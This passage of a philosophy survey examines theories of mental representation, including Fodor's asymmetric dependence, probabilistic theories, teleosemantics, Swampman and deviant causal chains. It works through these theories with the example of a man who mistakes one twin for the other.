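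A similar difficulty arises even within normal conditions. If P occurs only when Anna is nearby in good light, P might mean Anna or Anna-in-good-light. The normal conditions also help cause P, so the theory needs a principle for excluding them from P's content.

At the end of his 1984 paper, Fodor accepted that a causal theory must define normal circumstances so that no misrepresentation occurs in them. He wrote that we should simply accept this requirement if a workable theory depends on it. He hoped that the natural purposes of the brain's mechanisms might explain what is normal. The requirement seems hard to accept in Ben's case, because Ben saw Clara in normal circumstances and was wrong, unless her existence itself makes conditions abnormal.

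### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

By 1987, Fodor had a different proposal, which did without normal conditions. He noticed that some causes seem to depend on others. Clara can cause P, but only because Anna can. Anna's power to cause P does not seem to depend on Clara in the same way, so the dependence is asymmetric. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the theory, a mental symbol S means X if it meets three conditions:

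1. It is a law that Xs cause S.
2. If things other than Xs also cause S, their doing so depends on Xs' causing S, and Xs' causing S does not depend on it.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, so that if Xs stopped being able to cause S, the other things would stop at the same moment.

The word "law" fits Ben's case awkwardly. The encyclopedia's notes contrast Stampe, who had in mind causal relations between individuals, with Fodor, who meant laws connecting properties. Anna is a person, not a property, so to apply the theory to P we have to treat "being Anna" as a property that could appear in a law. Fodor's own examples avoid this problem because they concern symbols that mean dog or horse, and being a dog is a property.

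With that allowance, the theory handles Clara's case well. Suppose she has a small mole that Ben has never noticed. If he learned to look for it, Clara would stop causing P, but Anna would still cause it. Suppose instead that his brain changed so that Anna no longer caused P. Clara would stop causing it too, because she causes it only when he mistakes her for Anna. P therefore means Anna, and Ben is wrong when Clara causes it.

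P doesn't mean "Anna or Clara" for a similar reason. If Anna stopped causing P, it would no longer be a law that either twin causes it. But if that law failed because Clara had stopped causing P, the law that Anna causes P could survive. According to the notes, the matter is less simple than this, and Fodor gave one account in 1987 and another in 1990. On this theory, P doesn't mean the colleague's question either, since the question makes Ben think of Anna only because P is already connected with her.

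*Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning* (1998) describes the theory as an attempt to explain why meaning is robust. A symbol is robust if it keeps its meaning whatever causes it on a particular occasion. P needs to keep its meaning in this way when it occurs in front of Clara. Since the theory compares laws rather than counting occasions, Clara's move next door wouldn't affect the result.

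The third condition answers an objection about learning. A dog salivates at food and later, after training, at a bell. The bell would never have had this effect if food had not had it first, but salivation doesn't mean food in the way a thought can. Someone might also learn to recognise dogs by looking only at foxes, and we wouldn't want the resulting symbol to mean fox. Fodor replies that what matters is whether one connection would fail now if the other did, not which came first.

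Electrodes are harder to deal with. The current in the hospital makes Ben's nerve cells fire directly, and would do so whether or not Anna had any effect on them. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa made this objection in 1994. If a current or a drug can produce almost any pattern in a brain, then almost every pattern has a cause that does not depend on the thing it is supposed to mean, and the second condition almost always fails. A defender might count only what has actually caused P, which would answer the objection for people who have never had an electrode in their brains. But Ben has had one, and switching it on did not make his thoughts of Anna any harder to explain.

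Fodor can also point out that his conditions are sufficient for meaning but not necessary, so P might fail them and still be about Anna for some other reason. This protects the theory from a single counterexample, but it also means the theory doesn't settle whether P is about Anna. If the electrode argument is right, the theory will leave the meaning of nearly every pattern in a human brain unexplained.

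The retinal image poses another problem, which Fodor himself discussed in 1990. Suppose, unrealistically, that Anna causes P by producing just one sort of image. If that image stopped causing P, Anna would stop causing P. But if Anna's face changed so much that she no longer produced the image, she would stop causing P while the image went on causing it. Anna's causing P therefore depends on the image's causing P, but not the reverse, so the theory implies that P means the image rather than Anna.

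In reality, Anna produces many different images, and Ben can also recognise her voice. No single image is essential, so P doesn't mean any one of them. But the theory doesn't pick out Anna either. Each of the old images and sounds could still cause P if Anna changed completely, so their ability to cause P doesn't depend on hers. Anna could also still cause P through the other images and sounds if one image lost its effect. There may be no single connection on which all the others depend, in which case the theory assigns P no meaning.

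A third difficulty comes from jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people called "jade" before anyone could tell them apart chemically. Suppose that both caused a certain mental symbol. If either had stopped causing it, the other would have stopped too, since anyone who responded to one would have responded to the other. The symbol therefore does not meet the second condition for either mineral. It also fails the condition for jade in general, because its connection with jade would fail if its connection with either mineral did.

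The same would be true of Anna and Clara if neither a mole nor anything else distinguished them. The theory would then give no grounds for holding that P is about Anna rather than Clara, however long Ben had known her. This is awkward because twins were among the cases that made causal theories attractive. Judy caused the photograph and Trudy did not, however alike they were. A theory based only on what *would* cause P cannot draw this distinction, since anything one indistinguishable twin would cause, the other would cause too.

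The most serious objection is that the dependence may itself rest on meaning. P is a set of physical events, and many things should be able to cause such events independently, so the theory must explain why Clara can cause P only because Anna can. The natural answer, given above, is that Ben mistakes Clara for Anna. But that requires him to have a thought about Anna, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. According to the encyclopedia, several philosophers made this objection in the 1990s.

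As a defender could point out, the theory requires the dependence to exist and does not have to explain it. But a theory of how meaning arises from causes cannot rely on causal facts that exist only because of meaning. Without appealing to meaning, we could say that Clara causes P because light from her face has the same effect on Ben's eyes as light from Anna's. On that explanation, each woman's power to cause P depends on her having a certain kind of face, so there is no asymmetry between them.

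### What probability alone can do

Fodor's theory uses laws that depend on one another, which are hard to test for. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober ask how much a causal theory could explain using only probabilities. Such a theory starts with a list of possible causes of a perceptual belief and the probabilities connecting them to it, and must determine from these alone what the belief is about. The probabilities have to be objective, because if they measured someone's confidence, the theory would be explaining the content of beliefs in terms of other beliefs.

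Ben's figures show why the task is difficult. Suppose that a certain sort of retinal image forms on all 115 occasions when P occurs and on no others. P can be evidence for a candidate, and a candidate can be effective in producing P, and the two measures give different results:

| Candidate | Probability of the candidate given P | Probability of P given the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 83% | 95% |
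| Clara | 17% | 20% |
| Anna or Clara | 100% | 57.5% |
| The retinal image | 100% | 100% |

If P is about whatever it is the best evidence for, the disjunction "Anna or Clara" is a better candidate than Anna alone. Anna is a much better candidate if P is about whatever is most likely to produce it, because including Clara lowers the average. The American philosopher Robert Rupert based a theory on this second measure in 1999, restricting it to terms for natural kinds such as animal species and chemical substances. But the image produces P even more reliably than Anna does. Rupert may be able to exclude images because they aren't a natural kind, but the same restriction would exclude Anna. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests that the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" might make a child think of pigs more reliably than real pigs do.

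Roche and Sober consider eight basic theories, in four pairs. In each pair, one theory concerns the connection from the belief to its object, and the other concerns the connection from the object to the belief. One pair requires certainty, another any increase in probability, a third the highest probability among the candidates, and the last the largest increase. The two theories that require any increase are equivalent, because if A makes B more probable, then B makes A more probable.

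They set the theories an easy examination. To pass on disjunction, a theory needs only one possible set of probabilities on which it selects X and rejects both Y and X-or-Y. X and Y must never occur together, each must sometimes occur with the belief, and X-or-Y must not be certain in advance. To pass on distality, it must select the middle link of a causal chain over an earlier and a later one. Each link has to raise the probability of those that follow. Once we know whether a given link has occurred, earlier ones must tell us nothing more about what comes after it. The results, with P standing for the belief, are as follows:

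| P means X if and only if... | Disjunction | Distality |
|---|---|---|
| P makes X certain | Fails | Fails |
| X makes P certain | Passes | Fails |
| P and X make each other more probable (two equivalent theories) | Passes | Fails |
| X is more probable given P than any rival is | Fails | Passes |
| P is more probable given X than given any rival | Passes | Fails |
| P raises X's probability by more than any rival's | Passes | Fails |
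| X raises P's probability by more than any rival does | Passes | Fails |

No theory passes both. The seven distinct theories can be combined in 120 ways with "and" and another 120 with "or", and Roche and Sober prove that all 240 combinations also fail.

A theory that takes P to mean the most probable candidate given P fails on disjunction, because "Anna or Clara" is true whenever "Anna" is, and sometimes when "Anna" is not, so it is more probable. The theory does better on distality, because Anna may produce different images on different days and so be more probable, given P, than any one of them. In an example from Roche and Sober, the middle link of a causal chain has a probability of about 0.68 given the belief, against 0.64 for the earlier link and 0.63 for the later. They add that the disjunction of all the images might still be at least as probable as Anna.

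The theories that measure how much a cause raises the probability of P fail on distality because some of the effect is lost at each step. Write A for Anna's presence and I for the image. Under Roche and Sober's assumptions:

Pr(P | A) − Pr(P) = [Pr(I | A) − Pr(I)] ÷ [1 − Pr(I)] × [Pr(P | I) − Pr(P)]

The left side is how much Anna raises the probability of P, and the last bracket is how much the image raises it. Anna doesn't always produce the image, so Pr(I | A) is less than 1, which makes the fraction less than 1. Anna therefore always raises the probability of P by less than the image does. In the example, the probability of P across all 1,000 occasions is 11.5%. Anna raises it by 83.5 percentage points and the image by 88.5.

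The problem affects scientific theories as well as philosophers' examples. Roche and Sober quote Artiga and Sebastián on a region of the human brain that researchers usually take to represent faces. If cells there represent whatever their activity depends on most strongly, they may represent activity at an earlier stage of the visual system, not faces. Artiga and Sebastián call this extremely counterintuitive, and Roche and Sober prove what Artiga and Sebastián had only found plausible.

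Weaker versions of these theories do no better. A theory that gives only a sufficient condition for meaning X can never rule anything out, so it fails both tests. This is a problem for anyone who uses Fodor's reply about sufficient conditions to defend a theory based on probability. Theories that give only a necessary condition pass and fail in the same places as the originals. Roche and Sober also try replacing changes in probability with the standard statistical measure of correlation, and with a measure of shared information used by engineers, but both replacements fail on distality.

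One more attempt does pass. Instead of asking how much P raises the probability of X, it compares the squares of the two probabilities:

Pr(X | P)² − Pr(X)²

If P means the candidate with the highest score, the theory solves the disjunction problem for some probabilities and the distality problem for others. Roche and Sober find the formula rather strange, since there is no obvious reason to square the probabilities instead of cubing them. The theory also fails if the disjunction test requires both X and Y to make the belief more probable. Ben's case meets that requirement, because P is more likely when he sees Clara (20%) than on an average occasion (11.5%). The formula gives Anna a score of about 0.67 and Anna-or-Clara 0.96, so P again means the disjunction.

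Roche and Sober find the squared formula somewhat encouraging. They compare the search to a research programme in biology, which nobody should abandon just because it has not yet solved some problem. They are not particularly convinced that a correct theory would use only probabilities, and they say that failures of this kind are a reason to consider theories that add something else. In Ben's case, the figures leave out a lot, including the fact that he got to know Anna and not Clara, and what recognising Anna enables him to do.

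## Function as the source of meaning

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise at every beat, so counting what hearts do would not show that they are for pumping rather than thumping. But a heart that pumped silently would be working properly, while one that thumped without moving blood would be failing. Many philosophers hope to explain Ben's mistake in the same way. If P is for something that involves Anna, it can fail at this when Clara walks past, even if Clara walks past far more often.

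### What a heart is for

The word "for" must not refer to anyone's purposes here, because purposes are themselves about things. Most theorists therefore explain what a thing is for by its history. On an etiological account, a thing's function is whatever past things of its type did that explains why such things still exist. Hearts pumped blood around our ancestors' bodies, which kept them alive long enough to have children with hearts. Their hearts also thumped, but the thumping did not help keep them alive, so the heart's etiological function is pumping.

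The philosopher Larry Wright developed an early version of the theory that a thing's function depends on why it is there in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it results in Z. This seems to deny any function to a heart that has stopped, since no pumping results from it. It also assigns functions to things that don't have them. Suppose a man grips a pole, and an electric current runs through him and stops him letting go. His grip lets the current flow, and the current maintains his grip, so Wright's definition wrongly makes conducting electricity the grip's function. Later theorists avoided both problems by looking only at past selection. In 1991 the philosopher Karen Neander defined an organ's function as whatever organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors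 reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for it.

On this definition, a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. A thing can even have a function that it usually fails to perform, as the philosopher David Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics*. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, although that is what sperm are for. Functions can also be lost. A penguin's flippers descend from wings but are no longer for flying, so some theorists count only recent selection.

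### From functions to contents

Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explain content in terms of functions. They differ on whose functions matter and which part of the history determines what a state means.

In his later work, Dretske combined functions with his strict notion of information, holding that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He tested this idea on marine bacteria that cannot survive near oxygen. Magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet can draw them upwards to their deaths. This looks like a natural case of error, but the magnets worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this as the distality problem, since the bacteria detect the mud only by detecting the field.

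In 1986 Dretske answered that a creature represents the distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. Ben knows Anna by her face and her voice, and he could learn to know her by her footsteps, so P doesn't have the function of indicating any fixed list of images and sounds. Critics doubt that this is enough, and at any given moment Ben's ways of detecting Anna do form a finite list. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske still required learning for content that explains what a creature does, but he seems to have dropped the requirement for other content. On this view, P's content depends on what P indicated when learning recruited it to control Ben's behaviour. If waving when P occurred brought Ben smiles because P indicated Anna, P came to mean Anna.

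Neander also starts with causes, but she looks at the system that produces a state and asks what natural selection favoured it for responding to. If selection favoured a visual system for going into a certain state in response to red things, the state means red. To deal with distality, she adds a condition about means and ends. Let R be the state, C the distant object and Prox-C a nearer link, such as light on the retina:

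A neural response R means its distal cause C, and not the proximal cause Prox-C, if selection favoured producing R in response to Prox-C because this was a means of producing R in response to C, and not vice versa.

A system responds to the object by responding to the light, not the other way around. On her theory, P's content depends on what the part of Ben's brain that produces P has the function of responding to.

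The American philosopher Ruth Millikan gives more weight to the systems that use a state. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors survive only when there was danger, so a splash means danger at that place and time, even if many splashes are false alarms. Such signs belong to a system in which changes in the sign match changes in the facts. For example, the length of a honeybee's dance represents the distance to nectar, and the dance's direction represents the nectar's direction. Inside a single brain, one part can produce a state that another part uses. On this account, P's content depends on what must be true for the systems that use P to succeed in the way that explains why Ben has such systems.

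Papineau's original theory starts with desires. A desire's content is the result it has the function of producing, and a belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires it works with. If a hungry man goes to the fridge, the belief that sends him there means there is food in it, because food there will satisfy his hunger. Since every action depends on many beliefs, Papineau has to work out the content of each by comparing the sets it belongs to. He also has to explain new desires that no past selection favoured, such as wanting to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree. He could answer that they combine concepts that got their content from older desires. On this theory, P's content depends on who must be there for the actions P guides to give Ben what he wants.

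Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts instead from the tasks that a system performs. A task has an outcome that the system can reach from various inputs and in various circumstances, and that it keeps producing because of natural selection, learning with feedback or a contribution to the organism's own survival. In Egan's summary of the theory, the inner state must also stand in a relation to the world that the system can exploit, and the system must process the state by an algorithm that is crucial to its success. The relation may be a correlation, such as P's tendency to occur when Anna is near, or a structural correspondence, in which relations among inner states match relations among things, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. P's content depends on which of these relations explains Ben's success at tasks such as finding his friends in a crowd.

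Most of these theories imply that very simple organisms have representations. A plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light can meet Shea's requirement that a system produce an outcome from various inputs. The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that crediting plants and bacteria with representations adds nothing to an explanation of what they do. Some defenders of these theories dispute this, and others reserve representation for creatures whose senses can, for example, keep track of an object's size as its distance changes.

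### What the frog's state means

Philosophers have compared these theories using the example of a frog catching prey. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues reported that a frog will starve when surrounded by food that doesn't move, but will leap at any object that is about the size of an insect or worm and moves like one. *What really lives in the swamp?* (2025) describes how the four researchers recorded from nerve fibres thought to drive this behaviour. The fibres still responded when the target resembled a fly only in its rough size, shape and movement.

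Neander's theory implies that the frog's state means that there is something small, dark and moving. The visual systems of earlier frogs had no sensitivity to nutritional value, so selection could not have favoured them for responding to it. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there is frog food, because the system that shoots out the tongue has fed frogs only when food was there. Papineau's more recent work supports the same reading, and Shea's theory probably does too. Manolo Martínez and Marc Artiga prefer something like "fly", because the nature of flies explains why smallness, darkness, movement and nutritional value so often occur together. Dretske's 1986 theory gives the state no definite content if the frog was born with it and cannot learn new ways to detect its prey.

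These answers disagree about when the frog goes wrong:

| Content of the frog's state | Snapping at a small, dark piece of meat on a thread | Snapping at a small, dark, moving piece of cardboard | Snapping at an experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something small, dark and moving | No mistake | No mistake | Mistake |
| Frog food | No mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| Fly | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |

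Frogs with damage to the brain's thalamus snap at hands, and even at their own limbs, so Neander's theory allows for some error.

Fodor thought such disagreements showed that functions cannot fix content. Suppose that flies are the only small, dark moving things where the frog lives. Selection for snapping at flies is then also selection for snapping at small, dark moving things, and we can describe the frog's function either way. Millikan and Neander can each reply that their theories single out one description. Neander counts only properties that affect the frog's eyes, and Millikan counts what made snapping beneficial. But they arrive at different descriptions from the same history, so an appeal to function alone doesn't decide between them.

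Paul Pietroski described an imaginary species, the kimu, who are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around. Pietroski objects that a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would eagerly join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag in the middle. Neander's answer, that the state means "red", is much more natural here. Millikan accepts what her theory implies about the kimu, and asks how a tortoise could think of something as food if it could represent only what affects its senses, since nobody can see that a thing is nourishing.

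Millikan's theory also has to stop content from becoming too specific. The frog benefits only if the food isn't infected and no crow is standing nearby, but its state surely doesn't mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". She replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing a state with that content only if it were sensitive to signs of infection and crows, which it isn't. This reply is reasonable, but it brings back some of the causal sensitivity that Neander relies on.

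Neander supports her own answer by appealing to the science of vision, which explains how animals detect surface features before anything deeper. Mendelovici and Bourget (2020), in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, question whether this science studies ordinary aboutness. Certain shades of violet and red look more like each other than either looks like a certain yellow. Yet the violet and red surfaces each reflect light more like the yellow surface than like each other. Neander's theory implies that colour experiences represent these ways of reflecting light. Mendelovici and Bourget reply that the colours we seem to see must be something else, because they have a different pattern of similarities. Neander could accept that experience misleads us about what it represents, but she would then give up one of the ordinary judgements that a theory of content was supposed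 to respect.

### Look-alikes and the end of learning

Theories based on function handle the distality problem better than theories based on probability. The image on Ben's retina may make P more probable than Anna does, but the benefits of responding come from the objects themselves, such as the prey that feeds a frog or Anna when she keeps a promise to Ben. If content depends on what made a response worthwhile, P is not about the image, however reliably the image causes it. Neander's condition about means and ends also excludes the image, for a different reason, although some critics question whether that condition fits the rest of her theory.

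Look-alikes are more difficult. Uwe Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, explains how teleosemantics answers the disjunction problem. Applied to Ben, this answer implies that P means Anna if selection or learning preserved P because it led to behaviour that was useful with Anna but not with her look-alikes. For example, Ben gets lunch by waving at Anna but not by waving at Clara.

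Dretske's 1981 book relied on a period of learning to rule out look-alikes, so that Ben makes a mistake if Clara causes P after the period ends. Fodor objected in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* that there is no principled point at which learning stops and ordinary use begins. He also argued that if Clara had turned up during the training, Ben would have responded to her with P as well, so P would again mean Anna-or-Clara. Training also could not explain the content of any state that a creature is born with.

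The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't seem fatal, since there is also no exact moment at which a child becomes an adult. But Ben never stops learning, so if Clara moves in next door and starts waving back, he gets a small reward each morning for treating her as Anna. A theory based on learning may then imply that P slowly changes its meaning, and it needs to explain why the change isn't immediate.

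Etiological functions offer an answer to the point that Clara could also have caused P. The function of hearts depends on what they did in our ancestors' bodies, not on what they would have done in other circumstances. Likewise, if only Anna's company rewarded Ben's responses, Clara's power to have caused P is irrelevant. But a version of Fodor's frog problem remains. Whenever Ben met Anna, he also met someone with Anna's look, so we need a reason to say that P's function concerns the woman rather than the look.

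### A function that concerns one person

None of Ben's ancestors met Anna, so natural selection cannot have favoured a response to her in particular. But if waving, smiling and walking over had good results with Anna, those results could, through learning, give P a function that no ancestor's brain state had.

Alternatively, P may get its function from a more general mechanism. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) uses the term "derived proper functions" for functions that things get from the functions of the devices that produce them. An octopus changes its skin to match whatever it is resting on. On a patch of gravel unlike anything its ancestors encountered, it may produce a pattern that no octopus has produced before. The pattern still has the function of hiding this octopus on this gravel, because the mechanism that made it has the function of matching skin to surroundings.

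Millikan suggests that a mechanism for recognising faces can work in the same way. If selection favoured it for learning to recognise individuals, it can acquire the purpose of recognising a particular person. Anna plays the same role for Ben's mechanism as the gravel does for the octopus's skin. Ben's mechanism formed P when he got to know Anna, so P has the function of recognising her.

Whether this makes P about Anna, rather than about anyone who looks like her, depends on what the general mechanism is for. Grouping Clara with Anna was a mistake if the mechanism is for keeping track of individuals, however alike the sisters are, but not if it is for sorting faces by appearance. Our ancestors plausibly benefited from tracking individuals. A woman who shared food with someone who had once helped her could expect more help from that person, but not from a stranger with the same face. Faces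 would then be a means of finding the right person, as small dark specks are a means of finding food. A theorist who thinks that the frog's state means food can therefore say that P means Anna.

Neander's principle suggests the opposite. Ben's eyes can't detect which twin is in front of him, just as a frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value, so his visual system would represent the look the twins share. But she offered her theory only for sensory and perceptual states, and P also occurs when Ben remembers Anna. His visual system might represent the look, while the rest of his brain uses that representation to think about Anna. That would be a sensible account, but it doesn't explain what makes those thoughts about Anna.

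The appeal to a mechanism for tracking individuals also gives plausible results in other cases. If Ben had met only Anna, P would be about Anna even if no mole or anything else distinguished her from Clara. Fodor's asymmetric dependence could not explain this. If the sisters had secretly taken turns from the start, the mechanism would have had no single person to track, and it seems wrong to say P was about one of them. These results depend partly on an ordinary causal fact, which woman Ben was meeting when P was formed. Judy's photograph is of Judy for a similar reason. The function adds a reason to take P to be about the woman rather than her image, and a standard that Ben can fail to meet. It doesn't yet settle whether P would be about Anna if she had produced it by some freakish route.

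### Swampman

If content depends on history, a creature without a history should have no thoughts. In 1987, the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck him down in a swamp and, by pure chance, turned other matter there into an exact physical copy of him. Swampman walks out, greets Davidson's friends and goes back to writing philosophy. The argument against teleosemantics runs as follows:

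1. When Swampman appears, he is physically identical to Davidson, but neither selection nor learning has shaped any of his states.
2. A state that neither selection nor learning has shaped has no etiological function.
3. According to teleosemantics, a state without an etiological function has no content.
4. Therefore, if teleosemantics is true, Swampman has no beliefs, desires or perceptions.
5. But Swampman does have beliefs, desires and perceptions.
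6. Therefore, teleosemantics is false.

Some philosophers avoid the argument by changing how they define function. For Bence Nanay, a trait's function is roughly what would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes could have a function as soon as he exists. Critics have attacked this definition, and philosophers who keep etiological functions have to resist the argument at a different step.

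Neander and Millikan deny that Swampman has thoughts. Neander argues that we expect things that look designed to have come from selection or a designer, and that this habit misleads us about Swampman, who arose by accident. The idea that Swampman is conscious is harder to dismiss. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and this looks like a state with content. Dretske replied that consciousness also depends on history, while Neander and Papineau have argued that a creature could be conscious without representing anything.

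Millikan also distrusts the example on general grounds. She holds that members of a scientific kind are alike for a reason, which lets us learn about some by studying others. Human beings resemble one another because of their shared history, but Swampman resembles them by luck. On her view, he therefore belongs neither to the human species nor to the kind "thing that represents". Others compare him with XYZ, an imaginary liquid that resembles water and that people in 1700 might have wrongly called water.

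Papineau is willing to grant that Swampman would have thoughts. He takes teleosemantics to be a claim about what thoughts are in the actual world, so a merely possible creature cannot refute it. Critics reply that a theory that reduces content to selection cannot allow even the possibility of content without selection. Papineau has conceded that actual cases like Swampman would threaten teleosemantics.

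The case is less clear for thoughts about particular people. If lightning made a copy of Ben, including P, the copy would wave at both Anna and Clara without ever having met either of them. Nothing about him links P to one sister rather than the other, so it is hard to see how his P could be about Anna. Swampman is therefore a better objection to the claim that all content needs a history than to the claim that thoughts about individuals need one.

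### The first creature with a new state

Peters argues that evolution has already produced creatures like Swampman. Suppose a random mutation gives an animal a new inner state that occurs when a snake is near and makes the animal run away. The animal survives and passes the state on. Its offspring respond to snakes in the same way, but their state now has a short history of selection. Teleosemantics therefore seems to imply that the offspring represent snakes and their parent did not. Peters adds that every type of representation must have had a first owner, so these cases are not rare exceptions. He thinks the argument holds even if evolution is gradual, because it needs only a tiny step from a state that doesn't represent to one that does.

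This meets Papineau's demand for actual cases, but the judgment it relies on is much weaker than the one about Swampman. Swampman can talk about his career, while the first animal with a crude snake detector may do little more than flinch. Denying that the animal's state had content doesn't seem outrageous, and a defender of the functional theory could say that content, like function, builds up over generations. Real examples also leave room to dispute whether a new trait belongs to an older mechanism that already had a function.

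Peters credits another worry to Graham Macdonald. If the parent's state didn't represent snakes, then representing snakes cannot be what helped the parent survive, so selection favoured a state that didn't represent anything. A defender of the etiological theory could accept this and reply that the state helped because it occurred when snakes were near and made the animal run. On that theory, this success later gave the state its content.

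### Swampman in the laboratory

*What really lives in the swamp?* accepts Millikan's point that we cannot simply assume that Swampman has representations. It proposes using him instead to test what scientific explanations depend on. Researchers often find out whether part of a system matters by removing it. If an animal still performs a task in the same way after losing a brain area, it probably wasn't using that area for the task. Similarly, researchers can use cardboard prey in experiments on frogs and toads, even though it isn't real, because the animals only need to respond to it as they would to a fly.

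Swampman has no history of selection but is otherwise identical to Davidson. Suppose one laboratory studies him and another studies Davidson, and neither knows which man it has. Both record brain activity, test memory and navigation, and build models that describe inner states as representations. Those models should predict and explain equally well in both laboratories. If so, such explanations can succeed without a history of selection. And if we should define representation by its role in these explanations, as Millikan's followers agree, then we shouldn't define it by selection.

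The argument has to show that nothing else makes up for the missing history, just as a researcher who removes part of a brain has to check that another part hasn't taken over its function. Since neither group of researchers knows whom it is studying, it is hard to see what could make up for it. Defenders who count learning and survival as kinds of selection might say that Swampman acquires a history during his first morning. The paper replies that he could be studied sooner, and that if a few minutes of history were enough, millions of years of evolution would seem to add nothing.

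This is a serious challenge to the claim that brain science needs etiological functions, but it bears less directly on Ben's mistake. If the two laboratories had studied Ben and his copy from the swamp, both could have explained how light from a certain kind of face leads to P and then to a wave. But to explain why Ben was wrong to wave at Clara, his laboratory would have to find out which sister he knew. The paper sets aside abilities defined by history, such as recognising one's real mother, as outside the concerns of cognitive science. Recognising Anna, as opposed to someone who looks like her, is such an ability. The history it requires is Ben's acquaintance with Anna, which someone could accept without thinking that evolution has anything to do with what P means.

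## When the causal chain takes the wrong route

If P is about Anna because Ben got to know her, it matters how she affected his brain. Suppose Anna knocks a flowerpot off her balcony and it hits a passer-by. From then on, a strange pattern of activity occurs in his brain whenever it rains. Anna caused the pattern, but it isn't about her. Philosophers call a causal chain wayward, or deviant, if it starts from the right object but leads to a state by a route that doesn't seem to connect the two in the way a theory needs.

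A wayward chain starts with the right person but takes the wrong route. This differs from the disjunction problem, where the wrong person, Clara, is at the start of the chain that causes P. A theorist could therefore fully justify ignoring Clara without explaining what is wrong in the flowerpot case.

### Memory, perception and action

In 1966, the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed that remembering an event requires a causal link to one's own experience of it. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, retells one of their examples. Kent has an accident and describes it to his friend Gray. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first, so Gray tells him about it in detail. Later, Kent forgets that Gray told him and thinks he remembers the first accident. His picture of it is accurate, and the accident helped cause that picture, since otherwise he would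 have had nothing to tell Gray. But he doesn't remember the accident, because he learned about it again from Gray instead of retaining it from his own experience.

Martin and Deutscher therefore added a condition. The experience must leave a state in the person, now usually called a memory trace, and that state must help to produce the later picture when something prompts it. Gray's report and the diary are both outside Kent, so neither counts. Martin and Deutscher also required the trace to share some of the structure of what the person remembers. In *Memory*, Deutscher (2017) reports the view that without such a "structural analogue" we are only imagining or inferring. Langland-Hassan says that most philosophers now find this requirement too restrictive, because the form of a trace is for scientists to discover.

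Many memory researchers now think that several experiences can shape a single trace, which then helps a person remember each of them. If so, finding the trace behind a memory doesn't settle which event the memory is of. Langland-Hassan thinks a causal theory would then need something more, such as the person's intentions. P may well be such a trace, since many meetings with Anna shaped it. P could still be about Anna, because she was at all of them, but P alone wouldn't explain how Ben remembers one particular dinner.

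Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, imagines a man who seems to see a clock on a shelf. There is a clock there, but an expert is producing the man's impression by stimulating his cortex, and the impression would continue if someone took the clock away. Grice thinks the man doesn't see the clock, because it plays no part in causing his impression.

Being a cause is not enough either, since the sun and the man's own eyes also affect how things look. The philosopher H. H. Price suggested excluding them on the grounds that a change in the sun would alter everything the man sees, while a change in the clock would alter only part of it. Grice replies by imagining a dark night on which a separate hidden torch lights each of several objects. Tampering with one torch changes how only one object looks, yet nobody sees the torch. Grice concludes that the theory must specify how an object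 contributes, and he does this by example. When you look at your hand in good light, your hand makes it look to you as if there is a hand in front of you. Anything you see must affect you in that kind of way, "whatever that kind of way may be", and Grice leaves the details to specialists.

The clock in Grice's example has no effect, so the chain isn't wayward. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, cites a closer example of a wayward chain from the philosopher David Lewis, in which the scene in front of someone happens to cause a hallucination that matches it, but the person still doesn't see the scene.

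In action, the chain runs from a state of mind to an event in the world. In a 1973 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he didn't let go intentionally. According to Bill Brewer, the fact that they gave him a reason was causally irrelevant. Any equally frightening thought could have had the same effect.

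Davidson borrows another example from Daniel Bennett, in which a man shoots at his victim, misses by a mile and stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that events must roughly follow the course the agent had reasoned out. This might rule out the pig case, though Davidson isn't sure. It doesn't help with the climber, because there the causal chain goes wrong between his desire and the movement of his hands. Davidson says he despairs of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the reasons for it.

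Keil thinks Davidson was right to despair, because there is no natural division between normal and deviant causal chains. He compares deviant chains to a medicine's side effects, which differ from the main effect only in being unwanted, and no physical property corresponds to being unwanted. Alfred Mele suggests that the climber's motor control system might show a physiological fault. He describes agents whose motor systems shut down if anything interferes with the normal process, but leaves open whether humans are built that way.

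Not all of these cases bear directly on aboutness. Kent doesn't remember his accident, but the belief he got from Gray is still about it. The climber's desire is about letting go, whatever effect it has on his hands. A causal route can therefore be wrong for remembering an event but good enough for thinking about it, so we can't simply reuse the list of acceptable routes from a theory of memory or perception in a theory of content.

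### Names and what they were given to

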